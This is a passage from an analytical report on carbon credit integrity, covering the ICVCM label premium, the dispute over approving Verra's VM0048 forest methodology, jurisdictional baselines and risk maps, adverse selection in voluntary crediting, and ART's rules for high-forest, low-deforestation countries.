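Labelled credits cost more. The ICVCM's 2025 impact report gives an average premium of up to 25% across all project types, based on analysis by Calyx Global and ClearBlue Markets. It also cites Ecosystem Marketplace's finding that the price of landfill gas credits rose 35% after the ICVCM approved them in 2024, though other factors may have contributed to that increase.

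A 25% premium is unlikely to persuade a developer with a badly inflated baseline to change methodology. It would make up for losing only a fifth of the credits (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A project with the average fourfold overclaim that Swinfield and colleagues found would lose three-quarters of its credits with an accurate baseline. Even with the premium, its income would fall to about 31% of what it had been, assuming it could otherwise have kept selling unlabelled credits at the old price. For such projects, Verra's requirement to switch matters more than the premium.

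Rating agencies assess projects one at a time, so their grades can help test whether the label tracks quality. Calyx Global's *ICVCM CCP-label tracker* (2024) compares the firm's ratings of projects in approved categories with its ratings of projects in categories that the ICVCM had refused or that programmes had excluded. But in December 2024 no credits had yet been issued under the newly approved forest protection methodologies, while the unlabelled group included the old REDD+ projects. The comparison is therefore mostly between landfill gas and industrial projects and older forest, cookstove and energy projects, and it cannot show how good the labelled forest credits will be.

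### Four experts object to the REDD+ decision

The three forest protection methodologies that passed in November 2024, two from Verra and one from ART, caused the ICVCM's most public dispute. Under the best known, VM0048, developers no longer set the baseline. The ICVCM concluded that this change substantially reduces the risk of over-crediting.

Four of the ICVCM's experts disagreed in a published joint article. They argued that the three methodologies improved on the old ones but did not meet the ICVCM's criteria and could produce large volumes of credits not backed by emission cuts. They objected to the baselines, the additionality tests and the protection against reversals.

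Two of the four also left the Expert Panel. Climate Home News reported that both had resigned in protest at the decision, although Lambert Schneider left before the board made it. Schneider, a former co-chair of the panel, works at the Oeko-Institut, a German research institute and founding member of the ICVCM. According to Oeko-Institut's *Statement on the withdrawal from the ICVCM expert panel*, the institute withdrew from the panel in September 2024 because it feared that the ICVCM would approve credits that did not meet its own requirements. Juerg Fuessler, managing partner of the Swiss consultancy INFRAS, left after the decision. Fuessler (2024) wrote that he had withdrawn his application for another term, and warned that the decision could cast doubt on the quality of the whole assessment process.

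The ICVCM confirmed that four of the 26 experts disagreed with the approval, but that does not establish that the other 22 all supported it. Verra therefore overstated what is known when it presented the four as a small minority who had opposed an overwhelming majority of the 26-member Expert Panel. The 26 also include subject specialists as well as panel members, according to ICVCM's *All perspectives round the table*. The experts only advise, and the board made the decision.

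The membership of the REDD+ working group is a more serious concern for the ICVCM's independence. The group advised on Verra and ART methodologies that were up for approval, and its members included people from both programmes. Others came from Amazon, the forest project developer Wildlife Works, and environmental organisations such as the World Resources Institute. A spokesperson told Climate Home News that the ICVCM had deliberately built a "big tent" and regarded disagreement as a strength.

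There is no evidence that commercial interests decided the outcome. The market participants on the board had no vote, and the dissenters argued that the methodologies failed the criteria. But the full evaluation report is confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much weight the working group's views carried relative to those of the four experts.

The ICVCM replied that the board had considered each objection and answered it in its published observations. The spokesperson said some of the risks were unlikely to be material because of outside factors such as global deforestation trends, but did not elaborate. The ICVCM also promised to monitor how the methodologies performed. Monitoring may improve later credits, but by then companies could have used earlier ones to offset their emissions.

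Verra replied that no forecast can be perfect and that it would update baselines every four to six years. It also doubted that developers had better information than its own data about where a baseline was too high, and it expected errors in one place to cancel out errors elsewhere. The errors would cancel out only if developers were as likely to set up projects where the baseline is too low as where it is too high.

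The disagreement was partly about what a pass should mean. Fuessler accepted that the methodologies were real improvements, and the ICVCM gave weight to those improvements when it approved the methodologies. With only one label, the board had to treat a better but still doubtful methodology like either the best or the worst. Schneider suggested several grades instead, so that buyers could tell the difference.

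In April 2026 the board rejected the current form of ART's rules for areas with little deforestation. ART, a large forest programme, had already issued 58.4 million credits under those rules.

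## How does a baseline set for a whole jurisdiction take the estimate away from the developer?

VM0048, the forest protection methodology that divided the ICVCM's experts, gives each project a share of a single deforestation estimate for a whole country, state or province. Verra released it in November 2023 to replace methodologies that let developers make their own forecasts. Two companion documents contain its rules for "unplanned" deforestation, the piecemeal clearing by farmers, ranchers and loggers that most REDD+ projects try to prevent. *Estimation of Emission Reductions from Avoiding Unplanned Deforestation* (Verra, 2024), known as module VMD0055, divides the work between Verra and the developer. *Unplanned Deforestation Allocation (UDef-A)* (Eastman, Pontius and Dickson, 2024), which Verra calls tool VT0007, explains how to make the maps used to set each project's share.

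### One measurement of past loss

Verra first sets the boundary of the jurisdiction. It can use the whole country, the area of a government's REDD+ programme, or one or more neighbouring provinces that together cover at least 2.5 million hectares. Its data service providers then measure how much forest people cleared there over a historical reference period.

The providers work from a sample of plots spread across the jurisdiction. Analysts look at high-resolution satellite images of the plots and record which ones changed from forest to something else. They leave out commercial plantations, large natural disasters and big planned clearings, because none of these is unplanned deforestation. Suppose a state covers 25 million hectares and 2% of the plots lost their forest over ten years. The estimated loss is 500,000 hectares, or 50,000 hectares a year.

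That yearly average becomes the forecast for the whole jurisdiction. Nobody may raise it by assuming that clearing will speed up, which removes one of the two main sources of excess that Swinfield and colleagues identified. The average can still be too high if clearing has slowed since the years it covers.

The rules also reduce the estimate if the sample is imprecise. Providers express the uncertainty as half the width of the 90% confidence interval, divided by the estimate. They make no deduction up to 10%, and Verra does not accept an estimate above 20%. Between those limits:

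discount = uncertainty × 0.26

An uncertainty of 15% would lower the 50,000 hectares by about 4%, to roughly 48,000. The largest possible discount is just over 5%, so this rule can correct only small errors.

The reference period is normally ten years. In Verra's table of jurisdictions, Peru's baseline for 2020 to 2025 is based on clearing from 2010 to 2019. The one exception is the Brazilian state of Rondônia, for which the table lists nine years, 2013 to 2021. An earlier Verra notice listed ten years for Rondônia, starting in 2012. Baselines normally last six years, but the table lists five for the next ones in the Brazilian states of Pará and Mato Grosso, from 2025 to 2029.

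### Dividing the loss between places

A state's total does not show how much clearing to expect inside one project, so the providers map the forest at the start, middle and end of the reference period, in pixels no more than 30 metres across. They sort each pixel into one of four groups: never forest, still forest, cleared in the first half of the period, or cleared in the second half. The map must be at least 90% accurate for remaining forest and at least 70% accurate for cleared forest, with lower limits for open woodland.

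Developers can submit their own forest map of the project area at this stage. Their map replaces that part of the provider's map only if it is at least five percentage points more accurate on both remaining forest and clearing, tested against the same kind of satellite sample.

The providers next make a simple risk map, called the benchmark, based on distance from the forest's edge. Most tropical clearing happens close to already cleared land, so Eastman and colleagues sort the forest into 30 bands that are narrow near the edge and wider further in. In their example jurisdiction, 99.5% of the clearing happened within 2,175 metres of the edge, and all forest beyond that distance goes into the lowest-risk band.

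For each band in each local district, the providers calculate the proportion of forest that disappeared in the reference period. They apply the same proportion to the forest in that band and district today. A pixel 30 metres square covers 0.09 hectares, so if 20% of similar pixels disappeared, its expected loss is 0.018 hectares. The providers then multiply every pixel's expected loss by the same factor so that the map adds up to the jurisdiction's total. In the example, the factor was 1.079.

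The providers test at least two alternative maps against the benchmark. These can include other influences on clearing, such as distance to roads, rivers and towns. The providers fit each map to the first half of the reference period and use it to predict clearing in the second half. They compare predicted and actual clearing in blocks of land about the size of a typical project. An alternative can replace the benchmark only if its median error is lower in both halves.

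Developers used to choose the mapping algorithm, and in one of West and colleagues' tests the choice of algorithm changed the baseline more than twentyfold. Under VM0048, one map serves every project in the jurisdiction for the whole baseline period, so nobody can pick the algorithm that suits a particular forest.

To get a baseline, the developer sends Verra a digital file of the project's boundary and pays a fee. The provider adds up the expected loss in all the pixels inside the boundary, and Verra sends the developer the result. If the boundary changes during the audit, the developer has to request a new figure.

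### What the developer still controls

Suppose that the project's pixels add up to 1.2% of the state's expected loss of 50,000 hectares a year. Its baseline is 600 hectares a year. If the forest holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare that clearing would release, and the project loses 200 hectares, the calculation is:

(600 − 200) × 500 = 200,000 tonnes a year, before deductions

Verra supplies only the 600. The developer supplies the other two numbers, and the verifier checks them.

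| Decision | First-generation methodologies | VM0048 |
|---|---|---|
| Where to measure past clearing | Developer | Verra |
| How to turn past clearing into a forecast | Developer, from the permitted options | Fixed rule: the yearly average |
| How much of the forecast falls inside the project | Developer, from the permitted options | Data service provider |
| Emission factor | Developer | Developer |
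| Forest lost during the project | Developer | Developer |
| Where to put the project | Developer | Developer |

Raising the emission factor from 500 to 600 tonnes would raise the result from 200,000 to 240,000 tonnes without any change in the forest. To estimate the factor, the developer divides the forest into types, estimates the carbon in each type, and subtracts what would remain on the land after clearing. The developer can measure trees in sample plots or use published figures. (The example counts all the carbon at once. The module spreads the release from roots and dead wood over 10 years and from soil over 20, so a real project would earn fewer credits in its early years.)

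An uncertainty discount with the same 10% threshold applies here too, and it takes about 8% off an emission factor with an uncertainty of 30%. But the uncertainty calculation leaves out the equations that convert a tree's measurements into its mass. A developer who chose an equation that gave higher masses would therefore get more credits without a larger discount, unless the verifier objected.

The developer also measures how much forest disappears during the project, again from satellite images of sample plots. These measurements explained very little of the past excess, but errors in them could matter more under VM0048. When developers measured both the reference area and the project, a map that missed some clearing lowered both the baseline and the observed loss, so the errors partly cancelled out. Now that a provider measures past clearing for the baseline, a developer may miss clearing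 that the provider would have counted, with no matching error in the baseline to offset the mistake.

Developers' old maps typically recorded only 58% of the clearing on the European Union's maps. If the developer in the example recorded the same share, the 200 hectares would become 116. The table shows the effect of this change and of a higher emission factor or baseline.

| Change to the example | Tonnes a year | Increase |
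|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | |
| Emission factor 20% higher | 240,000 | 20% |
| Observed loss recorded as 116 hectares | 242,000 | 21% |
| Baseline 20% higher | 260,000 | 30% |

The new rules make an undercount that large less likely, because developers now have to use the same general method as the providers and add a margin for uncertainty. The last row also shows that the same percentage error has a larger effect in the baseline than in the emission factor, which is why Verra started with the baseline. Errors in the emission factor are also limited in practice, because nobody can plausibly claim that a forest holds ten times its real carbon, whereas some developers claimed to have prevented ten times as much clearing as they had.

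Verra and the developer share the work of estimating leakage, the deforestation that a project displaces to other land. Verra draws a belt of forest between 2 and 10 kilometres wide around each project and gives it a baseline from the same risk map. If the belt loses more forest than expected, the developer has to deduct the difference. Some people might clear land much further away, so the developer also surveys local households to find out how many of those clearing forest are recent migrants.

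According to Verra's *Corrections and Clarifications to VMD0055* (2026), the equation for the belt subtracted the figures in the wrong order, so displaced clearing came out as a negative number. A separate rule set negative totals to zero, so a developer who followed both rules could have avoided some or all of the deduction. Verra corrected the equation in May 2026. A mistake in a shared rulebook affects every project that uses it, though a single correction also fixes it for all of them.

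The developer also still chooses the site. Verra publishes free, lower-resolution versions of the risk maps so that developers can judge whether a project is feasible before committing to it. Developers can therefore see where the expected loss is highest before they draw a boundary.

### Who chooses, pays and checks the providers

Verra invites public bids and picks a provider based on expertise, experience in the jurisdiction, price and speed. The developer has no part in the choice. For the first 12 jurisdictions, Verra hired Clark Labs to make the risk maps. Two of the three people who wrote VT0007 worked there, and the third worked at TerraCarbon, a consultancy.

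For later maps, Verra signed five-year agreements with three providers: Agresta, Space Intelligence, and a partnership between TerraCarbon and the Clark Center for Geospatial Analytics. Verra assigns each jurisdiction to one of them. The providers and Verra split the fee that developers pay for their baselines.

The money still comes from developers, but a developer who dislikes a baseline can't take the fee to a more generous provider, whereas it can switch verifiers. Verra and the providers still have some incentive to be generous, because they earn more when more projects ask for baselines, and a jurisdiction with very low baselines will attract few projects.

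Providers must have no financial interest in any specific project, and Verra says it will end the contract of any provider found to have a conflict. Verra's wording of the rule does not mention selling data or advice to developers. Space Intelligence, for example, sells data to forest projects. VMD0055 even allows for a provider that runs a project in the jurisdiction it is mapping, in which case Verra itself works out the projects' shares.

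The data go through several checks before a developer can use them. Verra reviews the measurements of past loss, then a different provider reviews them. A third-party reviewer assesses the risk map. Anyone can report errors during the three weeks after Verra publishes a provisional version. But Verra appoints all the formal reviewers. The tool itself, VT0007, had less outside scrutiny than the maps, since Verra's page on it marks public consultation and auditor assessment as not applicable.

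Developers can still try to influence the maps by commenting on drafts. According to Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines and tight liquidity provides further support* (2025), developers complained that the early drafts set baselines too low, particularly in Indigenous territories and protected areas. Verra then revised its drafts for Pará and Mato Grosso. The developers may have been right, but they had a financial reason to look for baselines that were too low, and nobody had a comparable reason to look for baselines that were too high.

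### When a government sets the baseline

Two other systems also use baselines for whole jurisdictions, but give governments a much larger role. One is ART, the programme whose rules for areas with little deforestation were rejected by the ICVCM. It issues credits to national and regional governments instead of project developers. Under its standard, TREES, a government's baseline is normally its average forest emissions over the previous five years, and an auditor checks the figures.

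Crediting a whole jurisdiction solves some problems that remain under VM0048. A government cannot choose a convenient reference area or put its project where the map shows the most risk, because the accounts cover its entire territory. If farmers leave one valley and clear the next, the loss appears in the same total. But the government both compiles the estimate and earns the credits, so it now has the conflict of interest that the developer had.

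Verra's own version is the Jurisdictional and Nested REDD+ (JNR) framework. The government sets a reference level, which is the emissions it expects from the whole jurisdiction, and divides it among the projects within it. Credits go to the projects, the government or both, depending on which version of the framework the government chooses. In November 2025, the ICVCM clarified that its approval of VM0048 extends to projects in the version where only projects earn credits.

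A project that lies entirely inside a registered JNR programme has to join it, and the government then normally supplies the baseline instead of Verra. The reference level is in tonnes rather than hectares, so the government can also supply the emission factors, which leaves the developer with less influence than under VM0048 alone. Where both the government and the projects earn credits, the government also has a reason to keep the projects' shares small, because it cannot claim any tonne it gives to a project.

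Governments once had more freedom over how to divide the total. An early draft of Verra's *JNR Risk Mapping Tool* let them use whatever mapping approach they thought best, as long as an auditor assessed it. VT0007 now covers these programmes as well as individual projects. Private firms can also take part. Terra Global Capital (2026), a forest carbon company, published the baseline document for a JNR programme in Colombia's Chocó department.

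Buyers have a practical reason to prefer credits from government programmes. Airlines can use some carbon credits to meet their obligations under CORSIA, the United Nations offsetting scheme for international flights. The scheme accepts REDD+ credits from developing countries only if they come from jurisdictional programmes, according to Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026). A VM0048 project might qualify if its government brought it into such a programme.

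### Baselines that arrived after the years they covered

Verra published the first provisional maps, for three Brazilian states, in December 2024 and expected to finish them early the next year. In May 2025 it announced a delay to allow third-party review and public comment. None of its 13 planned maps was final at that point, and Fastmarkets reported growing frustration among developers who could not register projects.

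| Final maps available | Jurisdiction | Years the baseline covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Mato Grosso and Pará, Brazil | 2019–2024 |
| November 2025 | Peru | 2020–2025 |
| January 2026 | Acre, Brazil | 2021–2026 |
| January 2026 | Amazonas, Brazil | 2023–2028 |
| January 2026 | Rondônia, Brazil | 2022–2027 |
| May 2026 | Cambodia | 2022–2027 |
| May 2026 | Colombia | 2020–2025 |
| May 2026 | Mai Ndombe, DR Congo | 2021–2026 |

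In Mato Grosso, Pará and Colombia, the baseline period had ended before Verra published the final map. The baseline was in effect a forecast of past years, made with data that stopped in 2018 or 2019. Developers there could compare it with actual forest loss before deciding whether to start a new project.

When Verra released the May 2026 maps, it expected to release Guatemala's in the third quarter of that year. It planned to publish provisional maps for the next baseline period in Pará and Mato Grosso in the fourth quarter, nearly two years after that period began. Tanzania, Kenya and Zambia are harder to map because their forests are mostly dry and open, and thin tree cover is hard to distinguish from cleared land in satellite images. Verra was changing its mapping approach for these countries.

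The timing rules give developers some choice between baselines. A developer whose project joins partway through a jurisdiction's period can switch baselines when the next period starts or keep the first one for up to two more years. If the jurisdiction's period runs from 2020 to 2025 and a project starts in 2024, its developer can switch in 2026 or wait until 2028. Where clearing has slowed, the older baseline will usually earn the project more credits. Verra limits the option to wait once data for the next period exist.

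### The projects that verified early

Each of the 97 existing projects of this type must switch to VM0048 at its next verification once the final map for its jurisdiction has been available for six months. A developer who asks Verra to approve a verification before those six months are up can use the old baseline once more.

Calyx Global counted the projects affected in April 2026, when six jurisdictions had final maps.

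| Jurisdictions | Projects due to switch | Verifications pending | Pending ones expected to use the new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pará and Mato Grosso | 6 | 1 | not given |
| Peru | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia | 10 | 4 | probably 0 |

At most four of the ten pending verifications would therefore use the new baselines. Calyx Global says that some projects were unable or unwilling to wait for the maps, so not all of the developers were necessarily trying to avoid a lower figure. A developer who can't sell credits until the next verification may need the money. Whatever the developer's reason, the old methodologies produce more credits for most projects.

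Calyx Global applied the new risk maps to 15 established projects in Brazil and estimated that they would receive about 40% fewer credits on average. Almost half could lose 50% or more, some could lose at least 90%, and a few could gain slightly. With a 40% reduction, a project that would receive 60,000 credits under VM0048 could get 100,000 by verifying early.

If these estimates hold, changing the estimator has removed a substantial part of the excess, but it may not have removed all of it. A 40% cut would reduce the average fourfold overclaim in Swinfield and colleagues' synthesis to 2.4 times. This comparison is rough because the synthesis covered different projects in many countries.

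Calyx Global is more optimistic. It sees a credible way for VM0048 projects to reach a rating of BBB or higher, which it had never been able to give this type of project. It also found that Verra's maps closely matched its own assessments. That agreement is encouraging, but both sets of maps use many of the same variables, including distance to roads, rivers and towns, so they could share the same mistakes.

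The 40% figure is also a projection. In mid-April 2026 Verra had not issued any credits under VM0048, although the first were close. It is unclear whether it has issued any since. The final numbers will depend partly on the emission factors and monitoring results that developers submit. Calyx Global plans to compare those monitoring results with independent satellite data and to check whether projects in the same kind of forest choose similar emission factors.

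## Can a baseline set by a neutral party still be too high?

A baseline can be too high because someone who wants a high number picks the data or method to get it, or because the forecast is wrong even though whoever made it had nothing to gain. VM0048 leaves developers little room to bias the baseline, but it still assumes that people will keep clearing forest at the average past rate, and they may not.

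The project with a baseline of 600 hectares a year lost 200, so its calculated saving is 400 hectares. Suppose beef prices fell after the data service provider measured past clearing, so ranchers would have cleared only 400 hectares without the project. The project then saved only 200 hectares but gets credits for 400.

The baseline could also be too low. If clearing would have risen to 800 hectares without the project, a project that lost 200 saved 600 but gets credits for only 400. Together, the two projects saved 800 hectares and get credits for 800. The total credited stays about right as long as baselines are too low as often as they are too high and both kinds of project take part.

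### How far past averages miss

Swinfield and colleagues write that deforestation in jurisdictions without a programme differs from forecasts by as much as 100%. They cite two analyses, but neither contains that exact figure.

Oeko-Institut's *The ICVCM approval of three REDD methodologies presents risks to the integrity*, the joint article by the four experts who opposed the approval of VM0048, examined 54 countries with tropical moist forest. It used average forest loss from 2007 to 2016 as the baseline and compared it with loss from 2017 to 2022. Cameroon lost 213% of its baseline amount. Uganda lost only 23%, so a Ugandan programme that achieved nothing could have claimed 77% of the baseline as avoided deforestation. Uganda's baseline was more than four times its actual loss, which shows that a baseline can overstate loss by more than 100%.

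The other analysis covers 2,794 countries, states and provinces worldwide. Teo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in deforestation emission baseline methodologies and implications for carbon markets*, forecast deforestation from one period and checked the forecast against the next period of the same length:

forecast error = |predicted loss − actual loss| ÷ actual loss

The median error was 0.778, and 90% of jurisdictions had errors between 0.548 and 3.56. The error in the beef example is 0.5 (200 ÷ 400), which is smaller than in most of these jurisdictions.

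The 0.778 figure is not a direct test of VM0048, because it pools seven forecasting methods and several satellite datasets. It also does not distinguish forecasts that were too high from those that were too low. Both samples appear to include countries that had forest programmes at the time, and those programmes may explain part of the gap.

In the detailed results, longer reference periods gave smaller errors, which favours VM0048's ten-year average over the five-year average that ART uses. But simple averages did worse than regression models that accounted for influences such as population and income. Verra could use such a model, but that would bring back choices about what to include in it.

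### How voluntary entry turns error into bias

Joining a crediting programme is voluntary. If potential participants know more about their own forests than the programme does, those with generous baselines are the most likely to enrol, which economists call adverse selection.

van Benthem and Kerr (2011), in *Bigger Is Better*, set out the mechanism in a simple model. Each landowner knows whether clearing a plot would pay. The regulator sees the profit from clearing with a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and predicts clearing wherever the profit looks positive. It can make two mistakes:

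- It predicts clearing on a plot that the owner never meant to clear. The owner joins and earns credits for doing nothing.
- It predicts no clearing on a plot that the owner does mean to clear. The owner can't earn anything by keeping the forest, so he stays out and clears it.

The first mistake produces false credits, and the second can't make up for them because it produces no credits. In the main simulation, where most of the forest was not worth clearing, 45% of credits were false even though the regulator's errors averaged zero.

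When owners had to enrol plots together or not at all, the false share fell to 27% with ten plots and to 2% with 100, because mistakes on individual plots averaged out. This averaging is the best theoretical argument for crediting whole jurisdictions. But the simulations assume that errors on different plots are independent. A fall in beef prices or a change of president affects every plot at once, and the errors in Uganda and Cameroon were large at the scale of a whole country. VM0048 also benefits less from averaging than ART does, because projects join one at a time.

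*The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading* (Millard-Ball, 2012) simulated a scheme in which whole countries could earn credits for cutting transport emissions. A government knows its own plans for roads and fuel taxes, but the regulator may not. Any baseline generous enough to attract more than a handful of countries produced mostly false credits, and the false share was above 75% in most scenarios. Transport emissions in fast-growing economies are very hard to predict, so that percentage may not apply to forests.

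Under that scheme, a country whose emissions rise above its baseline earns no credits but owes none either. Suppose two places each have a baseline of 600 hectares of forest loss and do nothing to reduce it. One loses 400 hectares and earns credits for 200. The other loses 800 and earns none, although it would have to owe credits for 200 to cancel out the first place's. Forest programmes do make participants cover reversals, but a project that has never earned a credit has nothing to reverse. Baseline errors can therefore inflate the total number of credits, in that scheme and others, even if everyone joins.

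The United States' Acid Rain Program provides some real-world evidence. It let power plants opt in, and Millard-Ball cites the economist Montero's finding that plants with generous baselines were more likely to do so. Sulphur dioxide emissions rose as a result, and the damage outweighed the savings from cheaper abatement.

VM0048 is too new to have a comparable record, but selection is possible because some baselines arrived after the years they covered. Selection can also happen without anyone intending it. As the Oeko-Institut article points out, a project with too low a baseline may fail because its credits don't cover its costs, while one with too high a baseline survives.

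Swinfield and colleagues also warn that if people expect a jurisdiction to join, they may clear more forest beforehand, and that clearing would be counted in the baseline.

### What a risk map leaves out

Even if the forecast for a whole state is exactly right, the risk map can divide it wrongly within the state. The benchmark map under VM0048 assigns the same risk to a territory where Indigenous people hold secure title and a forest that anyone can enter, if both are in the same district and equally far from the forest edge. A more detailed map fitted to past clearing still can't show a reserve that the government has planned but not yet created.

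ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment REDD+/JREDD* (2024), which gives the board's reasons for approving VM0048, uses this example. A plot that the map marks as high-risk, but that the government is about to protect, could attract a developer and lead to over-crediting. Verra doubts that developers have better data than its own, but this doesn't resolve the problem, because a developer needs to know only one fact about one forest that the map misses.

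The board thought the risk was limited because a developer has to secure land rights and funding, and is unlikely to commit to a site for decades just to exploit a possible mistake in the first baseline. That is a fair point about deliberate exploitation, but a site with an inflated baseline also looks more profitable to investors, so it is more likely to be funded.

The board also argued that once projects are part of a government programme, too many credits for one forest would mean too few for another. This holds if the government's total limits what everyone can claim, but it gives no protection where projects enrol on their own. The board encouraged programmes to publish the gaps between predicted and actual clearing, and said it would consider requiring outside checks of each project's risk profile.

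### The dissenting experts, the board and Verra

The ICVCM's own criteria require a methodology to be unlikely to overestimate reductions, and very unlikely to overestimate them significantly for any one activity, after assessors have considered every source of uncertainty. The four experts said that VM0048, ART's standard and Verra's framework for government programmes all failed this test.

Their strongest point is that VM0048's deduction covers only uncertainty in the measurement of past clearing. It leaves out the risk map's errors and the chance that the past rate won't continue. In the beef example, the largest possible deduction would lower the baseline from 600 hectares to about 569, but the correct figure is 400. Verra sets a 20% limit on uncertainty in measurements of past loss. Teo and colleagues put the median uncertainty of trend and regression forecasts at about 25%, so many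 forecasts would fail that limit if it applied to them. Verra answers that nobody has perfect foresight, but that is a reason to make a larger deduction.

The effect of that deduction depends on whether it lowers the baseline or the final number of credits. In van Benthem and Kerr's model, a lower baseline generally reduces the share of false credits, although it also drives away some owners who would have saved forest. Paying less for each credit raises that share, because an owner who never meant to clear has no costs and will accept any price, while one who would give up farm income may not. A percentage cut to the final number of credits works like a lower price.

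The board accepted that baselines set from past averages would systematically over-credit places where deforestation was already falling for reasons unrelated to carbon payments. It approved the methodologies because it found no evidence of a "systemic decline" across tropical countries that was unrelated to forest policy or expected carbon payments. This is the wrong test, because over-crediting can occur without a general decline if developers choose jurisdictions where clearing is already falling. The test also excludes declines caused by forest policy, though a government might have adopted the same policy without carbon payments.

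Deforestation can also decline for other reasons. *Generating carbon finance through avoided deforestation* describes "forest transitions", in which deforestation slows over time partly because of changes in labour markets. The paper warned, before carbon markets grew, that baselines based on past averages would reward countries in such transitions for declines that would have happened anyway.

Verra replied that deforestation doesn't fall on its own, and that most places where it is falling already have REDD programmes or related efforts. That pattern could mean that the programmes work, or that they tend to start where deforestation is about to fall. Verra also cited Brazil, where political changes have caused large swings in deforestation. That example supports the critics, because a project that enrolled just before such a fall could earn credits for a reduction caused by an election.

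The board and Verra rely on regular baseline updates to limit the damage, and the dissenters agree that updates may help over time. But in the beef example, the project earns 100,000 excess credits a year at 500 tonnes per hectare, or 600,000 before its six-year baseline expires. The next ten-year average would still include four years at the old rate. If clearing fell by the same proportion across the jurisdiction, the new baseline would be 480 hectares a year, still a fifth too high. ART's rules also let a jurisdiction leave without penalty after one baseline period, even if deforestation then rises.

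The remaining objections vary in strength:

- **Leakage abroad.** None of the methodologies counts clearing that moves across a border. Verra says a project can't practically measure it, and the board expected displacement from VM0048 projects to stay local. That is plausible for small farmers, and less so for a whole country that exports beef or timber.
- **Additionality.** ART requires governments to submit a plan of action but, according to the dissenters, not to report on whether they carried it out. Nor must they show that carbon income was decisive. The board considered the plans sufficient and doubted that financial tests suit governments. It then promised to look at ways of linking reduced deforestation to particular actions, which is the evidence the dissenters wanted.
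- **Reversals.** Costa Rica, Ghana and Guyana each planned to put only 5% of their credits into ART's buffer. The board had a third party repeat ART's calculations under different assumptions, and the results supported ART. This is real evidence, though the dissenters noted that ART had published none of its own. They also cited a World Bank-backed programme in Zambézia, Mozambique, where renewed clearing in 2021 and 2022 wiped out all the reductions counted until then.

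The dissenters make the stronger case about the baseline itself. They showed that large errors are common and explained why the errors may not cancel out, and neither reply gives evidence that enrolment is random. But nobody has shown how much over-crediting this will cause under the new rules.

Swinfield and colleagues also consider independent data providers and the end of developer-chosen reference areas critical but insufficient improvements. They worry that VM0048 still relies on a forecast and on a risk map to divide it among projects, because forecasting was one of the two sources of excess they found in the old projects. An independent provider has no reason to exaggerate the forecast, but it can't predict deforestation any better than the developer could.

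### Credits for forests that are barely shrinking

A baseline set at a country's past average can also be too low. Guyana and Suriname have cleared so little forest that such a baseline would earn them almost nothing, however well they protect what remains. Da Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues (2007) warned in *No Forest Left Behind* that a forest payment scheme might leave out such countries, usually called high forest, low deforestation (HFLD) countries.

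ART's answer is to raise their baselines:

HFLD baseline = average emissions over the past five years + (0.05% × HFLD score × carbon stored in trees)

The score is always below one and depends on forest cover and the rate of deforestation. A hypothetical country might have a score of 0.8, past emissions of 10 million tonnes a year and 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide stored in its trees. The formula would add 1.6 million tonnes to its past emissions, for a baseline of 11.6 million. The country would then earn 1.6 million credits a year before deductions, even if its emissions stayed at 10 million.

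Paltseva and Funk (2023), in *Conservatively Issued Jurisdictional-Scale HFLD Credits Represent Additional Emission Reductions*, defend crediting jurisdictions with high forest cover and low deforestation (HFLD). They argue that enforcing forest law takes the same work whether it lowers deforestation or keeps it low, so it's wrong to count only the first as additional. There is evidence that these forests are under threat. Teo, Sarira and colleagues (2024), in *Charting the future of high forest low deforestation jurisdictions*, found that 310 HFLD jurisdictions lost forest 44% faster from 2002 to 2020 than their historical baselines implied.

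That is an average, however, and only 60 of the 310 went through a period of high deforestation. A higher baseline may be right for the group but far too high for a country that faces no new threat, and such a country has a strong incentive to enrol. Dezécache, Salles and Hérault (2018), in *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines*, raised the related worry that such countries might predict very high deforestation so that they would be paid even if they did nothing. ART's fixed formula limits how far a government can exaggerate, but it doesn't check whether any threat exists.

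ICVCM's *M49_ART_TREES_v2.0_HFLD_2026* (2026) sets out the changes that ART has to make before the board will reconsider its April 2026 rejection of these rules:

- Governments must describe their forest protection measures and how these address the main causes of clearing.
- They must provide local evidence that their earlier work significantly cut emissions, or that past emissions will significantly understate future ones. Auditors must then confirm a significant threat, comparable in size to the upward adjustment, at the start and at every renewal.
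- Auditors must check the government's carbon figures against other credible sources and publish the results.
- ART must stop reducing buffer contributions automatically for countries with stable past emissions, and must show that the contributions are adequate.

Approval would also depend on governments monitoring and covering reversals for 20 years from the start of their first crediting period.

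The buffer change removes a contradiction. ART raised the baseline because it expected deforestation to increase, but lowered the buffer contribution because deforestation had been steady. The check on carbon figures responds to a UN technical report on Guyana. ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Jurisdictional REDD+* (2026) cites that report as a sign that existing audit rules may not prevent overestimates.

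The board left one weakness in place, which is that ART reduces a country's credits for rising emissions only once those emissions are at least 15% above the past average. The invented country could therefore let its emissions rise to 11.4 million tonnes and still receive all 1.6 million credits. Even if the adjusted baseline of 11.6 million were exactly right, the country would have saved only 0.2 million tonnes. The board thought a lasting increase just below the threshold was unlikely, and it had no evidence for a better threshold because forest emissions vary naturally from year to year.

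Under the new requirements, the government that earns the credits would still supply the evidence of a threat, and the auditor would judge whether the higher baseline was justified. Some people involved in the assessment did not support the remedies. ART must resubmit the revised rules for a second decision. Credits issued under the old rules can't carry the label, but airlines can still use HFLD credits in the second phase of CORSIA, according to EDF's *Integrity Council outlines path forward for CCP eligibility of ART TREES* (2026).

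## Does measuring the baseline afterwards work better than forecasting it?

The project in the beef example received credits for 400 hectares a year, twice what it saved, because the forecast did not allow for a fall in beef prices. An ex post baseline avoids that mistake because ranchers outside the project respond to the same prices. Similar forest elsewhere would show a loss equivalent to 400 hectares instead of the 600 forecast, so the project would get credits for 200.

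Swinfield and colleagues want programmes to credit avoided deforestation this way, but none does yet. Verra already uses observed comparison land for two other kinds of forest project. VM0045 covers changes in how owners manage existing forest, such as cutting less timber or cutting it later, and VM0047 covers planting and regrowing trees. Under both, the developer or a firm it hires runs the comparison, so developers have more influence over the baseline than they do under VM0048.

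### Matching woodland to the national forest inventory

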